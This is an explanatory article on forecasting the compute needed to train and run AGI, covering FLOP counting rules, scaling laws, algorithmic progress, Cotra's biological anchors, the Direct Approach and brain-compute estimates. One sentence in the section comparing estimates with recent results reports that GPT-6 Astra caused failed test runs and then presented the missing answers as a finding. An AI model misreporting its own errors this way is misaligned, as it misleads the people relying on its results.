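# Forecasting the Compute Needed to Train and Run AGI

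## The quantities a compute forecast needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all cognitive work about as well as skilled humans. One common way to forecast when it will arrive is to estimate how much arithmetic it takes to produce such a system and how much to run it, then compare both amounts with the hardware that people own or can afford. Researchers call the total amount of arithmetic "compute" and measure it in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs per second.

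Better algorithms and data also reduce the compute needed for a given ability over time, so a forecast needs both a starting amount and a rate of decline. Published estimates of that rate range from under 2-fold to over 50-fold a year. A task that needs a million times more compute than someone can afford would become affordable in about twenty years at 2-fold a year, or about three and a half at 50-fold. Much of the spread in estimates arises because people use the same name for different measurements.

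### Training, running and two counting rules

Most of these forecasts start from large language models. Such a model consists of a very long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Training sets the parameters, and inference is running the finished model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on one family of models, divides training into two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token of an enormous body of text. In post-training, the developers tune it to follow instructions and improve skills such as coding and reasoning.

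Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the count that forecasters still use. To process one token, the computer multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations per parameter. Training adds a backward pass, in which the computer works out how each parameter contributed to the error, and the backward pass takes about twice the arithmetic of the forward one. Two plus four gives six:

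training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

running compute per token ≈ 2 × parameters

Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens, and then by six, gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for training. Meta reports the same figure, though it may well have used the same rule. Running the model takes 2 × 405 billion, or 8.1 × 10¹¹, FLOP per token, so a thousand-token answer takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. With the compute used for pre-training, the finished model could process about 47 trillion tokens.

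Many newer models use a mixture of experts, a design in which only a small part of the model's parameters is used for any one token. For these models, both rules should use the number of active parameters, as *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, does in its table of published models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The rules give 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training, about a quarter of the Llama figure, and 9.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token to run, about an eighth. Using the full 1.6 trillion parameters would overstate both by a factor of 33.

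The rules are approximations. They leave out most of the computation that relates each token to the tokens before it, and this gap has grown. Kaplan and colleagues dropped that term because they mostly used texts of about a thousand tokens, where it is small, but with very long texts it can dominate. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, at a length of one million tokens, V4-Pro uses only 27% of the FLOP per token that the company's earlier V3.2 uses. The simple rule would have put V4-Pro above V3.2, because V4-Pro has more active parameters. If one counts only pre-training tokens, the training rule covers only pre-training, and developers seldom publish how much compute they used for the rest of training.

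### What more compute buys

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error, called the loss, to its number of parameters, training data or training compute. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. In the simplest version, from Kaplan and colleagues, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, provided the developer splits the compute well between model size and data. Doubling the compute then lowers the loss by about 3.4%, and multiplying it by ten lowers it by about 11%. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰ times the compute, or roughly a million times as much. Compute forecasts therefore use powers of ten. However, nobody has a dependable formula for predicting from a model's loss whether it can do an accountant's work.

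How should a developer split a fixed budget? Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes and fitted

loss = E + A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. E is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for a model that is too small, the third the penalty for too little training. Minimising the loss while holding 6ND fixed, they found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. The usual rule of thumb, which the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats, is about 20 tokens per parameter. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that partly reconstructed the original data, disputes the confidence intervals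 that Hoffmann and colleagues reported, so the fitted constants deserve less trust than their decimals suggest.

To test the result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same compute budget as the older Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests and, by the running rule, takes a quarter of the compute per token to run.

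Developers now train well past 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model with long training takes little compute to run. *ÜberWeb* lists a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, or about 21,000 tokens per parameter. Training compute and running compute are thus partly interchangeable, so the compute needed to train AGI depends on how little compute it must take to run.

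### The curve that moves left

Chinchilla improved the split between parameters and data while keeping the same kind of model. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) calculates that the new split cuts the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 2 to 4 at the scale of the largest models of the time. This is an algorithmic efficiency gain, the factor by which better methods or data cut the compute needed for a fixed level of performance.

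Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, explains the idea with a graph in its newsletter *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Training compute runs along the bottom, with each step ten times the last, and capability runs up the side. With a given year's methods, more compute gives more capability, so the line rises. Better methods shift the whole line to the left, so the same capability takes less compute and the same compute gives more capability.

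Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since a reference year. A lab that uses 10²⁵ FLOP with methods four times as efficient as those of the reference year has 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute. Ho and colleagues estimate that between 2014 and 2023, physical training compute grew about a million times and methods became about 22,000 times as efficient, so effective compute grew about 22 billion times. They call the 22,000 figure a naive extrapolation, and they did not observe a gain that large directly in their data.

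The compute-equivalent gain puts a value on a single improvement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define it in four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C without the improvement.
2. Measure the performance with the improvement, at the same C.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to match that higher performance.
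4. Divide C′ by C.

One case Davidson and colleagues examine is Toolformer, a model of 6.7 billion parameters that its developers trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. The gain on those tests is therefore more than 20, for about 0.1% more training compute. But a calculator helps little with tasks such as writing a legal brief, and Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one test is not necessarily worth five times the compute overall. Some methods also increase the compute needed to run the model. Having a checker program choose among 100 candidate solutions gave a gain above 26 on a mathematics test, but each answer took about 200 times as much compute to produce.

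The picture assumes that the old and new lines are parallel. If the new line is steeper, the gain is larger for big training runs than for small ones, so no single factor describes it. Researchers call this a scale-dependent improvement.

### Converting rates into years

Some authors report the time it takes for the compute needed for a fixed level of performance to halve, and others report the factor by which it falls each year. A halving time of h months is equivalent to a yearly factor of 2^(12/h). Ho and colleagues found a halving time of about 8 months, which gives a yearly factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8.

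From g it is a short step to a waiting time. After t years the requirement has fallen by a factor of g multiplied by itself t times. Setting that equal to the fall one is waiting for, K, and taking logarithms gives

t = ln K / ln g

| Halving time | Yearly factor g | Years until a requirement falls 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 | 10.0 |
| 8 months | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| 6 months | 4 | 5.0 |
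| 3 months | 16 | 2.5 |
| 2 months | 64 | 1.7 |

A thousandth of the compute used to train the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model is 3.8 × 10²² FLOP, a little less than *ÜberWeb* lists for training a model of 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. If the compute needed to match a given model falls by a factor of 2.8 a year, a developer could match Llama 3 with that much compute after 6.6 years. If it falls by a factor of 16 a year, a developer could do so after two and a half years.

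Because the formula divides by the logarithm of g, errors in g change the forecast most when g is small. Raising g from 2 to 4 shortens the wait in the table by five years, while raising it from 16 to 64 shortens it by ten months. When decline has separate causes, their factors multiply. If methods cut the compute for a task threefold each year and the price of compute falls by a factor of 1.4 each year, the cost of the task falls 4.2-fold each year. These calculations assume that g stays constant, which is a large assumption over ten years.

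### Four questions about one capability

A forecast of when AGI will arrive depends on how much compute the first developer to reach a new capability will need. Better methods reduce this amount, and that reduction is called frontier progress. It is hard to measure because nobody can observe how much compute last year's methods would have needed for a capability that nobody reached with them.

Once one model has a capability, other developers can reproduce it with less compute. The yearly fall in the compute they need is called catch-up progress, and researchers can estimate it from released models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, picks a capability level, finds the models that reached it with less training compute than any before, and fits a line through them. Later developers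 have two advantages over the first. They know the capability is possible, and they can often train a smaller model on the leading model's outputs, which is called distillation. Epoch AI points out that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability but doesn't let anyone exceed the level the larger model already reached. The catch-up rate is suited to estimating how soon a smaller company could match today's best model. Forecasters who use it to date the first AGI need a separate argument, which they do not always give.

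The compute needed to run a given capability has its own trend. DeepSeek later reported, in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a model with 8 or 16 billion active parameters (the company lists both) whose base version performs on a par with that of V4-Pro, which has 49 billion, in the company's internal tests. By the 2N rule, the smaller model needs between a sixth and a third as much compute per token. Compute per task also depends on the number of tokens, so a model that writes ten times as many tokens of reasoning before it answers uses roughly ten times the compute. A comparison with a human worker also requires a speed. At ten tokens a second, the Llama model needs about 8 × 10¹² FLOP/s.

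The price a customer pays per token depends on chip prices, electricity costs, how busy the provider keeps its machines, and competition. A price war can halve the price without changing the amount of computation per token. Researchers who want to measure the technical trend have to remove these effects, for example by looking only at open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can download and run, and then dividing out the fall in hardware prices.

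The questions are easy to mix up because their answers can be similar numbers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, lists three published halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. Two of them are for the efficiency of training and the third is for the efficiency of running models, so the three don't independently confirm one fact.

### What counts as AGI

All four answers depend on which capability counts as AGI, and forecasters use very different definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding one. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. If a consultant costs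 $100 an hour, a system that does an hour's worth of the same work for $600 doesn't qualify. Forecasting when this kind of AGI will arrive therefore takes more than an estimate of training compute. In the April–May 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records.

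*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, uses a much weaker definition. It requires one system to pass a short list of tests, including a mathematics exam and a video game, and sets no limit on running cost. The forecasters' estimate was October 2027 in late October 2025 and August 2028 in July 2026.

Part of the gap of about two decades must come from the two groups being made up of different people. Metaculus offers a cleaner comparison because it also runs a question with a stricter definition. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market that copies the stricter criteria, includes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio with the system and try to tell it from a human. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters put the arrival of such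 a system at October 2032, four years later than the site's forecast that month under the looser definition.

The definition of AGI affects the measured rate of progress as well as the size of the target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* notes that an easy threshold makes better methods look unimportant, because early models could reach it with somewhat more compute. With a hard threshold, better methods seem to account for almost all progress, because early models might have needed an arbitrarily large amount of compute. A forecaster who raises the bar for AGI therefore needs to re-estimate g as well as increase K.

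## Estimating the compute needed to train an AGI

Nobody has trained an AGI, so forecasters infer the compute required from the human brain and its evolution, from the formula that relates a language model's loss to compute, or from the scores of existing models. Their estimates run from about 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. Each estimate assumes the methods of a particular year, so the physical compute it implies falls as methods improve.

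### Biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 methods. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. A system could meet this definition without being able to do every job. The brain is the only working example of general intelligence, and Cotra used several biological quantities, which she called anchors, as possible guides to the compute needed.

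The lowest anchor is the computation a human brain does in a lifetime. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a figure uncertain by a few powers of ten, it does 10²⁴ FLOP in its first thirty years or so (about 10⁹ seconds). Cotra raised this estimate by roughly a factor of a thousand because machine-learning systems need far more examples than children do, and because a few systems in 2020 had already come close to 10²⁴ FLOP without having transformative effects.

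The highest anchor is evolution. Natural selection took a very long time to find the brain structure a child is born with, and AI developers might have to repeat that search. Cotra estimated the computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons. If about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, most of them tiny worms, and they averaged 10⁴ FLOP/s each for a billion years (3 × 10¹⁶ seconds), the total is on the order of 10⁴¹ FLOP.

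Three more anchors assume a neural network that runs at roughly the brain's rate. Cotra's median network does 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of its experience and has about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Very roughly, the scaling laws of the time implied about as many training examples as parameters. What remains is the length of an example, meaning how long the model must act before it learns whether it did well. Cotra named this the effective horizon length. A model that predicts the next word finds out in about a second, while someone who sets a company's strategy may wait a year. In round numbers:

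- 30 seconds per example: 3 × 10¹⁴ × 30 × 10¹⁶ ≈ 10³² FLOP
- nine hours per example: about 10³⁵ FLOP
- a year per example: about 10³⁸ FLOP

The last anchor is the genome. Human DNA holds around 750 megabytes, far too little to list the brain's connections, so it must encode something closer to a procedure for learning. Cotra therefore considered a network that does as much computation as the brain but has only as many parameters to learn as the genome has bytes. Assuming long horizons, she estimated that training it would take around 10³³ FLOP.

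| Anchor | Approximate median (FLOP, 2020 methods) | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁴, or 10²⁷ after her adjustment | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of minutes to days | 10³⁵ | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of weeks to years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% is for the possibility that all of these are too low. To combine the anchors, Cotra gave each one a bell-shaped curve over powers of ten, multiplied it by its weight and added the curves. The median falls within the medium-horizon curve, near 10³⁵ FLOP, because the three lowest anchors (lifetime, short-horizon and genome) hold 35% of the weight and the medium-horizon anchor brings the total to 65%. The weights are Cotra's judgment, and a reader who thinks a model can learn long tasks from short examples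 would get a median perhaps a thousand times lower.

### Does biology constrain engineers?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would conclude that AGI should arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. Engineers use different mechanisms from biology, so a machine need not consume a similar amount of a given resource. In his view, the compute requirement depends mostly on the method used to build AGI, and whoever builds it will probably use a method that nobody had in 2020.

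In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain does about 10¹³ operations per second and expected supercomputers to match it by around 2010. Supercomputers did reach that speed, but researchers did not achieve human-level AI.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He read the estimate mainly as a rough bound. A much better method would let AGI be trained with less compute than Cotra's median, so the objection mostly suggests that her number is too high. An overestimate can still count against a confident claim that AGI is a century away.

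Cotra's report also gives a partial answer, because it does not assume that machines would match the brain's efficiency. In her median estimate, the network uses ten times the brain's FLOP/s, partly because human-made devices tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. Her distribution also allows for large errors in either direction.

The comparison with watts also overlooks Kaplan and colleagues' finding that loss falls predictably with compute. Nobody has found a similar law by which more electricity makes a fixed program smarter. The finding is a reason to care about compute, though it doesn't show that training an AGI would take a brain-sized amount. Karnofsky's bound also assumes that the methods of 2020 would eventually produce transformative AI if developers scaled them up far enough, which Yudkowsky doesn't grant. If those methods have some flaw that scale doesn't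 fix, 10³⁵ FLOP isn't an upper bound. The evolution anchor is the least informative, since most of its 10⁴¹ FLOP comes from the everyday activity of worms' nervous systems.

### An upper bound from imitating human text

*The Direct Approach* (2023), by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, both then at Epoch AI, estimates training compute without using the brain as a reference. A model that can write scientific papers an expert judge can't tell from real ones can presumably do much of the thinking that goes into a paper. The scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues gives the loss a model reaches with a given amount of training compute, so the forecaster needs to link that loss to the judge's ability to tell the papers apart.

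That link comes from statistics. The excess of a model's loss over the irreducible error, L − E, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those of real text, and it is also roughly the evidence that an ideal judge gains from each token. Evidence adds up, so

tokens an ideal judge needs ≈ ln(odds required) / (L − E)

Human judges are slower. Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the number of tokens by a slowdown factor to allow for this.

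Epoch AI built a forecasting model on this approach and polled its own staff for the two uncertain inputs. For the length of text over which the model must pass as human, the 80% range runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a midpoint of about 21,000 on a logarithmic scale. An average scientific paper has about 5,600. The median slowdown factor is 53. With these inputs, a worked example goes as follows:

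1. Require the model to pass as human for 21,000 tokens.
2. Divide by 53. An ideal judge must still be unsure after about 400 tokens.
3. Let "sure" mean 90% confidence, or odds of 9 to 1. The natural logarithm of 9 is 2.2, so the excess loss may be at most 2.2 / 400, or 0.0055 per token.
4. Find the combination of parameters and training tokens that reaches this excess loss with the least compute.

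With the constants Epoch AI lists for the scaling law, the calculation gives a model with about 9 × 10¹⁴ parameters, trained on 2 × 10¹⁸ tokens, for a total of 10³⁴ FLOP. This total is close to Cotra's median, although the two calculations have little in common.

Epoch AI treats such a result as a soft upper bound, because training a huge model to imitate people may not be the most efficient way to automate good reasoning. To turn the bound into a central estimate, the forecasting model reduces each value's distance from 10²⁵ FLOP, measured in powers of ten, to five-sevenths of what it was. In the example, 10³⁴ becomes about 3 × 10³¹. A further adjustment lowers the probability of the smallest values, because developers had already trained models with about 10²⁵ FLOP by 2023 and none was transformative.

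Small changes in the inputs change the estimate greatly, because with these constants the compute grows as roughly the 6.5th power of the accuracy required. Epoch AI calls the slowdown factor perhaps its most subjective input, and had no reliable data on how quickly trained judges can spot machine text. Before the adjustments, the example needs 7 × 10³⁸ FLOP if the slowdown factor is about 10, the 15th percentile of its range, and 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP if it is 290, the 85th percentile. The scaling law is another source of error. Using the constants from the 2024 replication of Hoffmann and colleagues' work, with everything else unchanged, lowers the requirement from 10³⁴ to about 8 × 10³¹ FLOP.

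Critics can also question whether loss is a good proxy for ability. Loss is an average over tokens, most of which are easy to predict, and a proof with one false step has almost the same loss as a correct one. Defenders can reply that an expert judge would notice the false step, so a model that passes the test can't make such mistakes much more often than experts do. This argument works for very low losses but doesn't show what a model can do at higher ones. A model that can write a convincing paper also may not be able to run the experiments the paper reports.

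The example also requires over 100,000 times as many tokens as Meta used for Llama 3, all of them as useful as the text used for the original fit. Nobody has that much text, so a developer would have to get the same ability some other way, perhaps by letting models practise on problems, which the formula doesn't cover.

### Extrapolating from test scores

A forecaster can skip the question of loss by plotting existing models' test scores against their size or training compute, then extending the line to see what a human-level score would require. The computer scientist Boaz tried this in 2022 in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*. His target was a system that could do the work of an above-average employee in many remote jobs. He used BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks on which 0 means trivial performance and 100 means roughly expert performance. Models at the time scored below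 20 on many of the tasks.

On one group of tasks, scores rose about 4 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 would take fifteen tenfold increases, which is absurd. But scores for the largest model, Google's PaLM, with about half a trillion parameters, were rising faster than this trend. One researcher whom Boaz cites guessed that 1 to 10 trillion parameters would be enough for expert performance on 80% of the tasks. So the same data supported estimates ranging from a modest increase in parameters to an impossible one, depending on how much weight one gave to the last few data points.

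Boaz gave an extremely rough estimate of 10 to 100 trillion parameters and thought such a model would still need new ideas as well. He assumed that training data grows in proportion to model size, so a model ten times larger takes a hundred times more compute. Starting from $5 million for GPT-3, he estimated that training would cost $50 billion for 10 trillion parameters and $5 trillion for 100 trillion, at the prices of the time. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, training models of these two sizes would take about 10²⁸ and 10³⁰ FLOP.

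He also explained why a high score may not be enough. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes twenty steps in a row without error only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. Most benchmarks in 2022 consisted of single questions, so they hardly measured reliability over many steps.

Task length is a better measure for that purpose. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. A forecaster can plot this length against training compute and extrapolate the trend to a target, such as a month of work (167 hours). Suppose that a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP manages one-hour tasks. Month-long tasks would then take about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP if each tenfold increase in compute triples the length, but under 2 × 10²⁷ if it multiplies the length by ten. Researchers usually plot task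 length against release dates instead, because they don't know how much compute was used to train most of the recent models.

### How much compute recent models took

If a developer publishes a model's parameter count and number of training tokens, the 6ND rule gives an estimate of its training compute. Otherwise, one can multiply the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. Both methods work for the largest Llama 3 model. Meta reports that training took 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, each with a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and achieved 38 to 43% of that peak. This gives 4.2 to 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with 3.8 × 10²⁵ from the 6ND rule. The difference is small and may come from hours spent on other stages or on interrupted work.

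The leading closed laboratories publish neither set of numbers. Outsiders base their estimates on photographs of data centers, executives' remarks and the speed at which models answer, and can easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest published for any model.

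Reinforcement learning makes the total even harder to estimate. In this form of post-training, the model attempts problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Writing an attempt takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and learning from it takes another 6. If a model with 100 billion active parameters makes 16 attempts at each of 10 million problems and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, this adds 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a tenth of what it needs for pre-training on 20 trillion tokens. With ten times as many problems, reinforcement learning would take more compute than pre-training. Developers almost never publish these quantities, although xAI's launch charts for Grok 4 suggest that the two stages took similar amounts of compute.

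A model's training compute also depends on what one counts. For a distilled model, some people would include the compute for the larger model it was distilled from, and others would include only the compute for the smaller model.

Newer models don't always take more compute to train. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and the more capable GPT-5 that August, but Epoch AI argued in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5 probably needed less. GPT-4.5 was mainly an attempt at much larger pre-training. By the time of GPT-5, OpenAI could get more improvement per FLOP by extending reinforcement learning on a smaller model. Extending it further would have required more problems and more testing, and competition left little time for that. Epoch AI expected training compute to grow again in later generations. OpenAI hasn't confirmed any of this, so the comparison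 is an inference from GPT-5's likely size and the state of reinforcement learning at the time.

### Checking the estimates against events

Grok 4 took about 500 times the compute of Cotra's unadjusted lifetime anchor and about half that of the adjusted one. But her anchors assume 2020 methods. Ho and colleagues measured efficiency gains of about 2.8-fold a year. At that rate, methods became about 170 times as efficient over five years, so matching Grok 4 with 2020 methods would take about 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The table makes the same correction for each estimate.

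| Estimate | Requirement (FLOP) | Methods of | Grok 4 in those terms (FLOP) | Position of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, unadjusted | 10²⁴ | 2020 | 9 × 10²⁸ | 90,000 times above |
| Lifetime, adjusted | 10²⁷ | 2020 | 9 × 10²⁸ | 90 times above |
| Boaz, 10 trillion parameters | 10²⁸ | 2022 | 10²⁸ | about equal |
| Boaz, 100 trillion parameters | 10³⁰ | 2022 | 10²⁸ | about 100 times below |
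| Direct Approach, worked example after scaling | 3 × 10³¹ | 2023 | 4 × 10²⁷ | about 8,000 times below |
| Short-horizon network | 10³² | 2020 | 9 × 10²⁸ | about 1,000 times below |
| Genome | 10³³ | 2020 | 9 × 10²⁸ | about 10,000 times below |
| Medium-horizon network | 10³⁵ | 2020 | 9 × 10²⁸ | about a million times below |
| Long-horizon network | 10³⁸ | 2020 | 9 × 10²⁸ | about a billion times below |
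| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2020 | 9 × 10²⁸ | about a trillion times below |

The positions depend heavily on how fast methods are assumed to improve each year. If they had improved tenfold a year, Grok 4's training compute would be equivalent to 5 × 10³¹ FLOP in 2020 terms, almost reaching the short-horizon anchor. Cotra expected much slower progress, with the compute requirement halving every two or three years.

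If the lifetime anchor were right, models of this size should already be transformative, and under Boaz's lower figure they should be able to replace many remote workers. The other estimates imply that they should still fall short. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026; dated 17 November 2026 in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None met the institute's standard for its employees, not even Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of general capability. Neither company has published the training compute of these two models, so they can't be placed exactly in the table, but they are newer than Grok 4 and probably have at least as much effective compute.

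An earlier round, in October, tested six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met on average 65% of the criteria by which Epoch AI would judge an employee. Every piece of work would still have needed revision or rejection. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a finding about those models.

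Hong and colleagues point out that the models may have satisfied the easy items, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that they are 65% of the way to automation. However, the researchers also biased the average downward by removing a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably at the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

The gap looks wider in scientific research, the kind of work that Epoch AI had in mind for the Direct Approach. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether models could independently invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. This result is early and based on a comparison with only one technique. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant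 Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newest models complete substantially more paid freelance projects, in fields ranging from architecture to video, than their predecessors did. A project counts as complete if human evaluators judge the result at least as good as a professional's.

These results count strongly against the lifetime anchor, which Cotra gave only 5% weight, and somewhat against Boaz's lower figure. They can't distinguish between the higher estimates, which all imply that a model of this size would fail. Still, it would be surprising for a model to satisfy two-thirds of an employer's criteria if the true requirement were a billion times greater. The results fit the short-horizon anchor better than the long-horizon or evolution anchors, since developers got this far mostly by training models to predict the next token.

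Cotra revised her forecast in the same direction before most of this evidence existed. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she gave more weight to short horizons and lowered the threshold for transformative AI, because a system that automates much of AI research could bring about the rest. Her median date moved from about 2050 to about 2040. In a published discussion with two other forecasters in November 2023, she gave a median of about 13 years until AI could do 99% of the jobs people then did fully remotely.

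## Estimating the compute needed to run an AGI

The compute needed to run an AGI determines how many copies could work at the same time and whether a copy costs less than a person. Developers pay for this compute for every hour the model works, whereas they pay for a training run only once. Estimates based on the brain mostly fall between 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A large language model writing text for one user needs only about 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s, but it also needs hundreds of gigabytes of fast memory, which usually runs out before compute does.

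### Estimates from the brain

Carlsmith's (2020) report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compared four methods of estimating the FLOP/s that would match the brain's abilities.

Carlsmith's mechanistic method counts the signals that pass between brain cells. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between neurons, and on average a signal called a spike crosses each of them 0.1 to 1 times a second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ crossings a second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each crossing, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

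The functional method estimates the compute needed to match a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, then scales that up to the whole brain. Moravec's 1988 figure of 10¹³ operations per second came from an early version of this method, based on the retina. In his 1998 version, the retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second, and a good program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, for a total of 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing tissue, so Moravec estimated around 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. He assumed that the retina does little besides detecting edges and motion, and that a gram of it computes about as much as a gram of any other brain tissue.

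The limit method uses Landauer's principle from physics, which sets the minimum heat released by erasing one bit of information. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts could power at most about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second. Converting this to FLOP/s requires an assumption about how many bits each operation erases, and Carlsmith puts the ceiling at roughly 10²¹ FLOP/s.

The communication method uses the amount of information brain cells send one another to estimate what a computer that moves as much information internally could do. Carlsmith discussed the method with Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano*, but treated it as preliminary.

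*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), which drew on consultations with more than 30 experts, concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is "more likely than not" enough to perform tasks as well as the brain. It gives a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. Both estimates assume that the right software already exists.

### Does an AGI need to simulate neurons?

Much of Carlsmith's range comes from uncertainty about how much of a synapse's behavior matters. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, argues that most of it doesn't, because an AGI has to compute what the brain computes but doesn't have to copy how neurons do it. Old game consoles show how much computation this can save. The Super Nintendo, released in 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted to reproduce its circuits exactly struggled to run his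 emulator in real time at 3 gigahertz, a thousand times faster. Less exact emulators had run the same games on 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s.

Byrnes takes the lower synapse count, 10¹⁴, because he thinks the higher one wrongly assumes that all neurons have as many synapses as the large cells of the cortex. He assumes at most one spike per second and 1 FLOP per spike, which gives 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. He regards this as a very conservative upper bound because he thinks programmers who understood the brain's algorithms might need only a hundredth of it, though he admits that he doesn't justify that factor. He gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC from 2023 could run, at human speed, an AGI that invents science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann did, once engineers had spent about three years making the algorithm more efficient.

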